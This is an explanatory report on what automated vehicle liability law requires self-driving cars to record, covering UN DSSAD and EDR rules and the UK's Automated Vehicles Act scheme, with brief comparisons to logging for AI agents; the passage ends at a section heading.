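# What automated vehicle liability law requires machines to record, and which of those duties suit AI agents

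## Why liability for machines depends on records

Automated vehicle liability law decides who pays when a vehicle that drives itself injures someone or damages property. Much of it grew out of ordinary traffic law, which assumes a person at the wheel. Technical standards have developed alongside liability law. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The vehicle's records connect these standards to liability law, because after a crash the facts that settle who must pay may exist only in data that the vehicle or its manufacturer holds.

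An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Nobody can cross-examine it, and the people in the car may not know what it was doing.

### Who is driving

Engineers and legislators classify driving automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, which comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines each level by the role that the design gives to the human user, the automation system and the rest of the vehicle. The level doesn't depend on what the user actually does, so a Level 2 car remains Level 2 even if the driver falls asleep. At Level 2 the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise throughout. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2024) places the important boundary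 between Levels 2 and 3, and says that only systems at Levels 3 to 5 may permit the driver to disengage from driving.

*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains how Level 3 and Level 4 systems differ in practice. At Level 3, a human must take over when asked, and the system has to ask early enough for the driver to react, which usually means a few seconds. Within its approved conditions, a Level 4 system detects all its own limits and can always put the vehicle into a safe state by itself, for instance by stopping at the roadside, so it can also run with nobody on board who is able to drive.

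An ADS's operational design domain is the set of places and conditions its manufacturer designs it for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature that handles motorway traffic jams and one that drives in a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The same page explains that levels describe features, and that a feature may be switched off or unavailable for much of a journey. Control can pass between the human and the ADS several times in one trip, so a court can learn very little from a car's make and model about who was driving at the moment of impact.

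An automated driving system hands control back to the human by issuing a takeover request, which British law and the UN texts call a transition demand. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which covers automated lane keeping on roads without pedestrians or oncoming traffic, the system checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movement or a hand on the controls. If it has not detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. The request combines a visual signal with sound or vibration and must escalate within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop. For some seconds, the system is still driving while the human already has a duty to take over, so responsibility for a crash in that interval is especially hard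 to assign to either of them.

### What a claimant has to prove

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence leaves a fact unsettled. It usually falls on the injured person. How much proof is needed varies by country. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, notes that common law countries require a probability above 50 per cent, while most civil law systems traditionally require something close to certainty.

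Under fault liability, a person pays because they were careless. After a crash, liability therefore depends first on who was in control, and then on whether that person took proper care. Someone who was not driving cannot have driven badly, though they may have ignored a takeover request or neglected maintenance. Some laws, including Germany's, presume that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise.

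Under strict liability, a person who runs something dangerous pays when that danger causes harm, even if they were not careless. The claimant still has to connect the harm to the vehicle, but the Expert Group points out that motor liability statutes of this kind require only that the car was "involved" or "in operation". A pedestrian with a broken leg can meet that test without any data on whether a human or an ADS was steering.

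Product liability makes a manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defective product, again without proof of carelessness. The claimant must show that the product's design, manufacture or instructions were defective and that the defect caused the harm. This is difficult for software. The Expert Group compares two smoke detectors that fail to sound. An inspector can see the bad wiring in one, but only an analysis of the code will reveal the firmware error in the other. Software that has kept learning since it left the factory is even harder to analyse.

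After compensating the victim, the insurer can seek its money back from whoever was ultimately responsible, often the manufacturer. To recover from a manufacturer, it must prove that a defect existed and caused the crash, as the victim would have had to do in a product claim. Strict liability therefore mostly postpones the dispute about the machine. The victim benefits by staying out of that dispute, which continues between the insurer and the manufacturer. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, German insurers often lose at this stage because they cannot prove a specific breach of duty and have limited access to the system's data.

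### One crash, with and without a human driver

Suppose a human driver runs into the back of stationary traffic on a motorway. Someone in the next lane saw her looking at her phone, the tyre marks show that she braked late, and the other side has the right to question her. A court can decide from that evidence whether she was careless.

Now suppose the car had a Level 3 system. The witness in the next lane still saw a woman looking at a screen, but that proves almost nothing, because she was allowed to do so while the system was engaged. The case depends on whether it was engaged, whether it had issued a takeover request, how many seconds she then had, and whether the software detected the queue at all. The witness could not have seen any of this. The driver can testify that she had switched the system on and heard no warning, but she has an obvious interest in that account, as the manufacturer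 does in the opposite one. EUDARTS Group's *EDR in Europe*, from a group of crash-data specialists, also observes that vehicles with anti-lock brakes, stability control and automated functions may leave fewer conventional physical traces.

Knowing that the ADS was driving would not establish what caused a crash. The Expert Group gives the example of an autonomous car that hits a tree. The hardware or original software may have been badly designed. The car may have misread correct data or received incorrect data. The manufacturer or an outside firm may have issued a faulty update, or the owner may have failed to install one that would have prevented the crash. If a court cannot tell which cause was decisive, European legal systems either hold nobody liable or hold everyone who might have caused the harm jointly liable. Most choose joint liability. The Expert Group finds both results unattractive,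 since one leaves the victim with nothing and the other makes people pay for harm they did not cause. The problem extends well beyond cars. The European Commission's (2022) impact assessment for a proposed directive on AI liability says the characteristics of AI in general make the burden of proof hard to meet.

### Four things that "record" can mean

Lawyers, engineers and regulators use the word "record" for different kinds of information, and a record that settles one dispute may be useless in another. The examples below use the same motorway crash.

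| Kind of record | What it can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Whether the human or the ADS was driving at a given moment | The system issued a takeover request at 08:14:02; the driver braked at 08:14:09 |
| Perception and commands | What the sensors and software registered, and what the software ordered the vehicle to do | The software registered a stationary lorry 40 metres ahead and ordered no braking |
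| Physical outcome | How the vehicle moved and what its safety equipment did | Speed fell from 58 km/h to zero; the front airbags fired |
| Explanation | Why the system acted as it did | Engineers trace the failure to training data with too few stationary lorries |

Here, "decision record" means stored data from which others can establish who or what was in control, what the machine perceived and commanded, and what happened as a result. Somebody has to construct an explanation from that data, and the explanation can be wrong even when every figure in the log is right. The Expert Group also warns that a learning system's decision criteria may be hard to explain and often require costly expert analysis.

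Vehicles carry two main kinds of recorder. An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of vehicle motion and restraint data around a crash, whoever is driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) excludes audio and video from its definition. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) stores what the automated driving system did and when it was engaged. *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary of UN guidance on the rulemaking tracker GlobalAutoRegs, describes both time-stamped records, which note when an event such as activation occurred, and time-series records, which store continuous data around a trigger such as a collision.

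The same distinctions apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps, using software tools and accounts, with little human direction. An agent that deletes a customer database or places a ruinous order leaves no physical traces, and there may be no witnesses. Its logs can be the only evidence of what happened, including whether the command came from the agent or from an employee with the same password.

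### Does liability shape the record?

One hypothesis is that liability rules determine which facts the parties will dispute, and the law then requires machines to record those facts. If the driver is liable for taking over too late and the manufacturer for a malfunction, the timing of the takeover request can decide the case, so the law requires the vehicle to store it. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages give this explanation for Germany's storage duty for Level 3 cars.

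The Expert Group proposed requiring producers to build in logging where the information is "typically essential for establishing whether a risk of the technology materialised". Under this proposal, if the log is missing or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it, the court would presume the fact that the log would have proved, unless the other side rebuts the presumption. The element of the claim to be proved therefore determines what data must be logged, as it should under the hypothesis.

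The UN has become less committed to using its recorder to determine liability. Doherty, who co-chaired the expert group, quotes its mandate in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (2021), which was to specify data that can "establish the cause of any crash" and identify the status of both the system and the driver. In September 2019 the parent working party had agreed that the recorder's purposes included legal responsibilities and liability, alongside research and monitoring of vehicles in use, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Comparison of EDR versus DSSAD* (2019). By May 2022 some experts wanted to concentrate on how well the system performed, while others also wanted to reconstruct crashes and determine liability, as GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2022) reports. Four months later the working party decided that the main objective was to monitor safety performance and identify when the ADS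 was in control. Other people could use the data for liability, but that "was not the primary goal", according to the report in GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022).

This is strong evidence against the simple version of the hypothesis, that recorders exist to serve the courts. It is weaker evidence against the claim that liability influenced what they record. The working party kept identifying who or what was in control as one of its main objectives, and a fault claim against a driver depends on that same fact. As a UN body that writes vehicle standards and leaves civil liability to national law, it may also have had its own reasons for describing the purpose as safety.

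Safety oversight is nonetheless the most serious rival explanation. Regulators need data to check whether a system on the road performs as its manufacturer promised, whether or not anyone sues. According to the account reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the 2026 regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its structured argument that the system is safe, and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

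Privacy law, by contrast, keeps out of the record some data that a court might want. Slides by the European Commission (2020) describe an EU requirement that the EDR be unable to store information that would identify the individual vehicle, its owner or its holder. UN Regulation No 160 excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. An investigator can still read the data from the wreck, which limits the loss. But the memory must have room for at least three events, so without dates someone has to show by other means which one was the disputed crash.

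The Expert Group would require logging only where it is proportionate, given its cost, its technical feasibility and whether the same information is available elsewhere. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) recommends storing data from the five seconds before an event, the same as an EDR, because it finds no facts to suggest that a longer recording would change the outcome of a crash analysis. That may well be true for speed and braking, but it looks doubtful for a dispute about a takeover, where the warnings before the request can alone last 15 seconds.

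These explanations overlap, since an engineer trying to improve the brakes and a lawyer suing over them want much of the same data, but they predict some different requirements. If liability shapes the record, countries with different liability rules should require different data, and people with claims should have a way to obtain it. Safety oversight should lead to reports to a regulator on near misses and malfunctions across whole fleets, even when nobody was hurt. Privacy should lead to missing fields and deletion deadlines, and cost should lead to short recording windows and exemptions for data that a vehicle does not already collect.

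## The United Nations standard for recording automated driving

The UN first required a recorder for automated driving in Regulation No 157, which covers a single feature, automated lane keeping. Every vehicle with that feature must have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which records only time-stamped entries. It makes an entry when the driver switches the system on or off, the system issues a takeover request or starts an emergency manoeuvre, the vehicle begins to stop by itself or detects a collision, or the system or vehicle suffers a severe failure. Each entry carries a date, a time accurate to within one second and, where it applies, a reason, so an investigator can tell whether a driver pressed the off switch or pulled on the steering wheel.

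In the motorway crash described in the previous section, those entries would establish whether the woman looking at the screen was driving, but not whether the software had detected the stationary queue. The 2026 rules keep the time stamps and add a second layer of data relevant to what the software detected.

### From one feature to any automated driving system

The World Forum endorsed general guidance on the recorder in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). Drafters then moved the guidance's content into the annexes of two new regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. The World Forum adopted the regulations on 24 June 2026, according to the lawyer Gardner (2026) in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*. They apply to automated driving systems in general,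 and UN Regulation No 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles.

The standard has two texts because there are two treaties. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States is a party. Under the 1998 agreement, each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and a country that decides it cannot do so must notify the World Forum and explain why. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, sets out this procedure in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

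Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July gives governments six months to object. If more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation fails. Otherwise, it takes effect on the day it counts as adopted, no earlier than the end of January 2027. UN News had expected this to take about a month.

Experts settled the recorder provisions late. The March 2026 draft still had text in square brackets, and one table had a blank where it should have specified whether images were mandatory. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the recorder group agreed in April to make them mandatory. The amendments that went to the June vote also revised the recording specifications, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). NHTSA's notice and the American industry comments on it concern the earlier January draft.

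### What the recorder stores

Under the UN guidance, time-stamped events include switching the feature on and off, leaving the operational design domain, and fallback responses, which are what the system does when it can no longer drive normally. Chen and Hynd (2025) give a longer list in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, which summarises work at the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) for the British government. Their list includes takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, severe faults and unexpected handovers. It also includes what the system did to prevent a takeover it assessed as unsafe. A record of this could decide a case in which a passenger grabbed the wheel and the car resisted.

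Time stamps matter most when the events in dispute last many seconds. In May 2026 the UK Department for Transport showed the recorder group the alert sequence from a collision that the US National Transportation Safety Board had investigated. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the first alert lasted five seconds and the second eight, and only the third, 13 seconds into the sequence, instructed the driver to put their hands on the wheel. A recording that starts seven seconds before impact would miss the beginning of such a sequence, but time-stamped entries have no such limit.

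Chen and Hynd give collisions and fallbacks started by the system as examples of events that trigger the second layer, the time-series record. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), carmakers and parts suppliers object to borrowing the triggers that lorries' event data recorders use. They call sudden deceleration too sensitive a trigger, and prefer a detected collision together with either the airbag system or a new independent signal. Recording every hard stop could fill the memory with ordinary braking, but with the narrower trigger, a collision that the vehicle fails to detect would leave no time series.

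Once triggered, the recorder saves what the system perceived and commanded, along with the vehicle's movement and location. It records what the system perceived as "detected objects", a term the recorder group defined in February 2026 after a proposal by the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It also saves images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

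### How it differs from an event data recorder

An EDR has a narrower purpose. UN Regulation No 160 defines an event as a physical occurrence that reaches a trigger threshold, or the firing of a restraint that cannot be reset, whichever comes first. Chen and Hynd point out that in practice an EDR typically records only crashes severe enough to deploy the airbags, so it may not record a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. In such a collision, the person outside the car is hurt, and the people inside may have noticed very little.

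| | EDR (Regulation 160) | DSSAD for lane keeping (Regulation 157) | DSSAD for any ADS (Regulation 185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a record | A crash above the threshold, or a restraint such as an airbag firing | A listed event, such as a takeover request | A listed event for time stamps; a trigger such as a collision for time series |
| Contents | Vehicle motion and restraint data | Type of event, reason, date and time | Time-stamped events, plus detected objects, commands, motion and location around a trigger |
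| Images | None | None | From 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after |
| Shows whether the ADS was driving | Outside its basic purpose | Yes | Yes |

The UN is also revising the EDR. In March 2026 the recorder group chose to sample certain data ten times a second instead of twice, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At 110 km/h, that is one reading every 3 metres instead of every 15. Industry objected to the burden, but regulators wanted the detail to reconstruct accidents, which helps courts as well as safety engineers.

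The group has put off deciding what an EDR should record in a vehicle that also carries a DSSAD, because the two sets of rules overlap. A successor group is due to hold its first session on 30 November 2026. Its draft mandate, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, is to write EDR rules for automated vehicles and to consider more sensitive triggers and data that survive a fire after the crash.

### Choosing a minimum data set

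In a project that the UK submitted to the UN group, TRL researchers listed the data elements in an automated vehicle that might be useful to a DSSAD. They worked with collision investigators to sort these into "must haves" and "nice to haves", then drafted a specification for each priority element. They weighed what an investigator would need against the recording burden on manufacturers, and checked international standards to confirm that vehicles already had the data and could feasibly record them. The burden on manufacturers therefore shaped the minimum data set before anyone had negotiated over it.

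Chen and Hynd tested whether the data set was sufficient by working through plausible incidents. They compared the behaviour expected from the manufacturer's safety claims, the behaviour the ADS software commanded and the vehicle's observed motion. They say that this comparison can reveal inconsistencies among the three.

Suppose a manufacturer has promised that its car brakes for stationary vehicles, and the car hits a parked lorry. The record can help identify the fault, and different faults often mean different defendants. If the record contains the lorry but no brake command, the software detected the lorry and did not act on it. If it contains a brake command but the speed hardly fell, the investigator should look at the brakes or the road surface. If the lorry is missing from the detected objects, the trouble probably began with perception.

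Chen and Hynd describe the recorder mainly as a tool for monitoring safety, but they also write that if the ADS was in control, the record can establish that the manufacturer would be liable instead of the user on board (in Great Britain, the authorised self-driving entity would be liable instead of the manufacturer). The UN working party had decided in 2022 that liability was not the recorder's primary goal, but at least one government still brought it a data set whose designers' objectives included "determining system responsibility". This supports the view that liability influenced the contents, though the same data set serves safety monitoring and nothing in the project distinguishes the influence of liability from that of safety monitoring.

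### Why planning is missing and images are present

Engineers often divide automated driving into perception, planning and action. In planning, the software predicts what other road users will do, compares possible manoeuvres and picks one. TRL advised recording perception and action but not planning.

This limits what a court can learn. If the software detected a pedestrian at the kerb three seconds before impact and ordered braking one second before, the record would show both events, two seconds apart. It would not show whether the software had predicted that she would wait, or had ruled out braking because a car was close behind. Those explanations could matter a great deal if the claimant has to prove a defective design, but the delay alone might be enough if the legal test is only whether the vehicle drove as well as a careful human.

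There are good practical reasons for the exclusion. Manufacturers build their planning software differently, so a common format would be hard to write, and there could be far more discarded alternatives than commands. Internal plans could also reveal a company's trade secrets. Chen and Hynd want the time series to answer two questions, "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?", and neither question covers why the ADS responded as it did.

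Some newer systems, called end-to-end systems, use a single AI model to turn sensor data into driving decisions, so they have no separate planning stage to record. In October 2026 Japan told the UN's ADS group that it is hard to see how these systems decide or to reproduce their behaviour, and that investigators will struggle to find the root cause of an accident. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan later proposed exploring explainability as a basis for root-cause analysis, which could lead to amendments to Regulation 185. If regulators follow this proposal, they will have to decide whether an explanation produced by or for the system should be trusted as much as a sensor reading. The same question arises with the reasoning traces of AI agents.

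TRL adds images because object detections show only what the system recognised. A pedestrian missing from the list of detections may have been hidden behind a van, or she may have been in plain view while the software failed to recognise her. An image lets a human judge what the list left out, and it becomes more valuable as software grows harder to inspect.

Images also have weaknesses as evidence. A camera can miss at night what radar or a laser scanner detects, so a dark frame doesn't prove that the vehicle couldn't have sensed the obstacle. Images also capture passers-by who have no part in the dispute, which raises privacy questions that a list of numbered objects mostly avoids.

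### Seven seconds on a dark motorway

One of TRL's cases takes place on a motorway at night. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 30.6 metres a second, and the hazard ahead is visible from eight seconds out, or about 244 metres. A seven-second recording begins when the car is about 214 metres away. A ten-second recording would begin at about 306 metres. (All three distances assume that the car keeps its speed, and if it brakes, it covers less ground in the same time.)

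The shorter window loses one second of visibility, or about 31 metres. This loss hardly matters for judging whether the car could have stopped, because firm braking at 6 metres per second squared would stop it in about 78 metres. If the hazard is visible in the first image but enters the list of detected objects only three seconds before impact, the record contains at least four seconds of delay, which is ample evidence of late detection.

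The moment the hazard first came into view is harder to establish, because an investigator needs at least one earlier image in which the hazard is not yet visible. The hazard is visible throughout the seven-second recording, so the images alone cannot show whether the car had one second of extra warning or five. The ten-second recording includes two seconds of apparently empty road before the hazard appears. It would also show more of the car's approach, such as whether it had already slowed for the darkness. A manufacturer arguing that the hazard appeared too late and a claimant arguing that the car was going too fast could both want those extra three seconds.

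A seven-second window covers the emergency well but covers the events leading up to it poorly. Any fixed window leaves something out, and a longer one needs more memory and records more about other people.

The trigger creates a larger gap. If the car detects the hazard at once and brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it stops after about 233 metres, some 11 metres short of the hazard. Without a collision, the collision trigger never operates, and gentle braking is unlikely to count as an emergency manoeuvre. The recorder may therefore hold nothing about the episode except that the ADS was switched on.

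The loss of these images can matter even when the car did well. Suppose a driver behind is surprised by the braking, swerves and hits the barrier without touching the automated car, then claims that it slowed for no reason. The images that would have shown the hazard no longer exist, so a manufacturer with a good defence cannot prove it. Regulators also lack this evidence, because a collection of collision recordings contains the system's failures but few of the occasions on which it avoided a collision.

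A near-miss trigger would close part of this gap. It could use time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed of approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented an analysis of such a measure to the recorder group in September 2025. By March 2026 the group had moved near misses to a second phase and was still asking what the term meant and how much recording them would add to safety. Even a working trigger could miss the most cautious responses. In the gentle stop above, time to collision never falls below about 3.3 seconds, so a two-second threshold would save no data.

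### Storage, access and the missing deadline

Manufacturers can store DSSAD data in the vehicle or elsewhere. Under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data must in either case be readily available through an electronic interface that follows a public standard. If the vehicle has manual controls, its display must also show when the feature was switched on and off, although data protection rules can restrict access to the exact times.

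These provisions help an injured person less than they seem to. A standard interface lets an expert read the data without the manufacturer's private tools, but the expert first needs lawful access, and who gets it depends on national law. If the data are stored on a company's servers, having the wreck may not help at all. The restriction on exact times is also a problem, because disputes about a takeover often depend on what happened within seconds. A driver might be able to show from the display that the system had been active that morning, but still need a court order to prove that it was active at 08:14.

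The 2025 guidance set no retention period. Chen and Hynd, writing just before the World Forum endorsed it, expected UN rules to require storage "for a defined period". GlobalAutoRegs's summaries of the adopted Regulation 185 mention no such period, but summaries can omit a figure, so this is weak evidence that the regulation lacks one. The industry paper on heavy vehicles refers to storing time-series data "over several months", which suggests that manufacturers expected a duty measured in months. The British government has proposed 39 months. The length of the period matters because injured people often sue long after a crash, and recorders with limited memory eventually overwrite old entries.

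The guidance that accompanies the new regulations is unfinished. It explains existing requirements without creating new ones, and the World Forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The United Kingdom has asked what a DSSAD should record after a vehicle brings itself to a safe stop. A car stopped in a live lane can cause a second crash several minutes after the first recording ends.

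### Reports from the whole fleet

The recorder preserves evidence of particular events. A separate duty, in-service monitoring and reporting, requires manufacturers to monitor how their systems perform on the road and to report safety-related incidents and system failures to the authorities. The January draft of GTR 26 combined periodic reports with reports on individual occurrences, and set thresholds for which occurrences counted as "significant" or "critical". These thresholds included an injury needing medical attention and damage that left the vehicle needing a tow.

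The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected to both. It argued that "medical attention" might include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a trivial bump might make an automated vehicle undrivable by slightly damaging a sensor. The second point is persuasive, because being undrivable is a weaker sign of a serious crash in a car that cannot drive without its sensors than in an ordinary car. Regulators still have reason to pay attention to minor bumps, since a pattern of them is useful information about a fleet even if no single one justifies an investigation.

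Monitoring can also use events that no collision trigger would capture. The European Commission tested possible warning measures on a driving dataset containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, and presented the results to the UN group in October 2026. Following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that the measure ranks a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88 times in 100. That is accurate enough to help find worrying patterns across a fleet, but not to establish what happened in any one incident.

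Fleet reporting is what we would expect if recording rules exist to improve safety, but manufacturers also expect the material to reach the courts. The Alliance warned that safety documents, occurrence reports and DSSAD data would form "an extensive evidentiary record". Parties to American lawsuits have broad powers to demand documents from each other, and the Alliance feared that this would put an "unprecedented legal burden" on manufacturers. It still supported ratifying the regulation, but asked the US government to prevent claimants from using internal safety analyses as admissions.

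## United Kingdom: a named company answers for the driving

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised self-driving vehicle in Great Britain will need a company to answer for it before it goes on the road. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity, and a public register will identify it. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the vehicle's insurer pay the injured person first, then lets the insurer claim the money back from anyone else who is liable. Under both Acts, the outcome depends on whether the ADS was driving at a given moment, but neither lists the data that a vehicle must store. The 2024 Act leaves that to ministers' regulations, most of which do not exist yet.

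### Three roles

Most of the scheme comes from a four-year review by two public law-reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which ended with their report *Automated Vehicles* (2022). Under the Act that followed, the Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle that can travel autonomously, safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. A vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or the road around it in order to step in immediately. A Level 2 car cannot qualify because its driver must monitor the road in this way.

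Each authorisation must specify how a person engages and disengages the self-driving feature. That description determines whether the feature counts as engaged under the Act's rules on regulation and on the user's immunity. An "active" entry in a vehicle's log therefore needs to follow the legal definition, which might differ from the manufacturer's definition of when its software is running.

The authorised self-driving entity can be a carmaker, a software designer or a joint venture between the two. It has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally while the authorisation lasts. It must also be of good repute and good financial standing.

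Some self-driving features need a user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so while the feature is engaged. Other features need nobody ready to drive. On journeys that use them, a licensed no-user-in-charge operator must detect and respond to problems, such as a breakdown in a live lane. Using a vehicle this way without a licensed operator will be a criminal offence. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the detailed rules, notes that one company might be both the authorised self-driving entity and the operator.

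If an authorised car runs a red light while driving itself, nobody in it has committed an offence. Under the 2024 Act, the vehicle instead "commits a traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence had an individual been in control, assuming nothing can be proved about that individual's state of mind. The Secretary of State can then fine the authorised self-driving entity, order it to prevent similar infractions, or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. The fines and orders do not apply if the infraction was wholly due to the operator's breach of its own licensing rules. Deciding which company was responsible could require records from both, since the vehicle's log might include a request for help, but only the operator's log would show whether anyone answered.

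### When the person at the wheel is immune

A user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. This immunity covers steering, speed, signals and lights, but not the user's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge can still face prosecution. In other respects the law treats the user as the driver.

The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked vehicle that the user has chosen to leave. It also does not protect a user who deliberately interferes with the equipment to make the feature work outside its authorised places and circumstances.

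The most important exception concerns the takeover request, which starts a "transition period". By the end of that period, the user must take control. The Act gives no number of seconds. Instead, it obliges the Secretary of State to set requirements so that, as far as is reasonably practicable:

- anyone who might legally be the user can perceive the request, including people with disabilities;
- the period is long enough to prepare and take over;
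- the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime;
- a further signal marks the end of the period;
- the vehicle copes safely if the user does nothing.

Suppose a car issues a takeover request at 08:14:02, with a ten-second transition period. If the car is still driving itself when it hits a van at 08:14:09, the woman at the wheel is immune. If she took control at 08:14:07, she was driving when it hit the van, but she keeps her immunity if something the car did earlier caused the collision and she drove as a careful and competent driver would after taking over. If she never responded and the collision came at 08:14:15, after the transition period had ended, she can be prosecuted unless it happened because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response.

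To tell these cases apart, a court needs to know when the request was made, when the period ended and when any handover happened, as well as whether the ADS was active. The UN's lane-keeping recorder is accurate to one second, which would usually be enough but might leave doubt about an offence at 08:14:12.

In a criminal trial, a person relying on the immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. The vehicle's data may be her only evidence of either. If she argues instead that the car failed to cope after the period ended, she need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This lighter burden makes some sense, because whether the car failed to cope is an engineering question that she is less able to answer. But the facts she must prove herself could be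 just as hard for her to establish if the company holds the log.

### The insurer pays first

An ordinary motor policy covers the driver's liability to other people. If she drives carelessly and breaks her own wrist, that liability cover pays her nothing, because she has no one to sue.

The 2018 Act changes this for accidents that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer must compensate the people injured, who can include the insured person at the wheel. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then claim against anyone else liable to the injured people, such as the manufacturer. The Scottish Law Commission's summary of the joint review calls this a "secondary claim".

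Suppose the car in the example hits the van and injures both drivers. The van driver's injuries are worth £20,000 in damages, and those of the woman in the car are worth £12,000.

| | ADS active | ADS inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Van driver | The car's insurer pays £20,000 without proof of carelessness | The car's insurer pays £20,000 if the van driver proves that she drove carelessly |
| Woman in the car | Her insurer pays £12,000, less any reduction for her own carelessness | She gets nothing from liability cover if she alone caused the crash |
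| Insurer's recovery | It can claim against the manufacturer or anyone else liable | It probably has no one to claim against |

The same insurer probably pays the van driver either way, so the entry matters most to the woman, the insurer and the manufacturer, who therefore cannot be neutral witnesses. The woman needs it to read "active", and the manufacturer would prefer "inactive". The insurer pays £32,000 if the entry reads "active" and £20,000 if it reads "inactive", so, ignoring legal costs, it gains from an "active" entry only if it expects to recover more than £12,000.

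The log entry nearest the impact could also mislead. If the woman grabbed the wheel half a second before the collision, the log might show that the ADS was inactive at impact, even though its late braking had made the crash unavoidable. Liability under the 2018 Act depends on what caused the accident, so a court would need the sequence of events as well as the final status.

The insurer owes the woman nothing if the accident happened wholly because she negligently let the car begin driving itself when that was inappropriate. Its policy may also exclude or limit her claim if the accident resulted from software changes she made in breach of the policy, or from her failure to install an update that she knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. Resolving a dispute about software requires a record of the version installed, which a log of activations and collisions would not include.

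According to the Scottish Law Commission's summary, the insurer is generally liable only if the vehicle was insured at the time, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of ordinary uninsured drivers, does not cover claims under the 2018 Act. The review recommended closing this gap. It also found that product liability law under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is hard to apply to new technology, but did not think reform was essential before self-driving vehicles arrived. That judgement is reasonable for victims, who have already been paid, but it leaves insurers to test the difficult law.

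### Five kinds of data, kept for 39 months

Recommendations 73 to 75 of the joint review cover keeping and sharing data. According to an article in the New Law Journal, the proposed minimum record includes any detected collision, the location, time stamps, whether the system was activated or deactivated, and whether it issued a takeover request. Insurers need this data to establish that the vehicle was where the claimant alleges and whether the ADS was engaged.

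The Commissions first proposed keeping these data for three years, the standard period for bringing a claim. Half of those who responded agreed, while the rest were split between thinking this too long and too short. Claims often arrive on or just before the last day, and the insurer then needs time to request the data and the company needs time to find and preserve them. The Commissions therefore added three months, for a total of 39 months. The period runs from the date of recording, according to Mondaq's *The Law Commissions joint report automated vehicles*, a law firm's summary.

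The New Law Journal article objects that 39 months will not cover every injury case, because children have longer to sue. In England and Wales, the three years they have to sue normally start on their eighteenth birthday. A child hurt at the age of six could sue almost 15 years later, long after the company had deleted the log. An early request from the insurer would solve this in many cases, but the child's evidence would then depend on someone else acting in time.

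The insurer faces a similar problem when it claims against a manufacturer, because that claim comes after it has settled with the victim. By then the insurer may already have the activation record, but it may not have asked for the perception data that would help prove a defect.

These proposals are strong evidence that liability law can shape recording duties. The 39-month retention period is the limitation period plus an allowance for handling claims, and the activation entry shows whether the vehicle was driving itself, which liability under the 2018 Act depends on. Safety monitoring might require the same entries, but it would not explain the choice of 39 months.

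### Who gets to see the data

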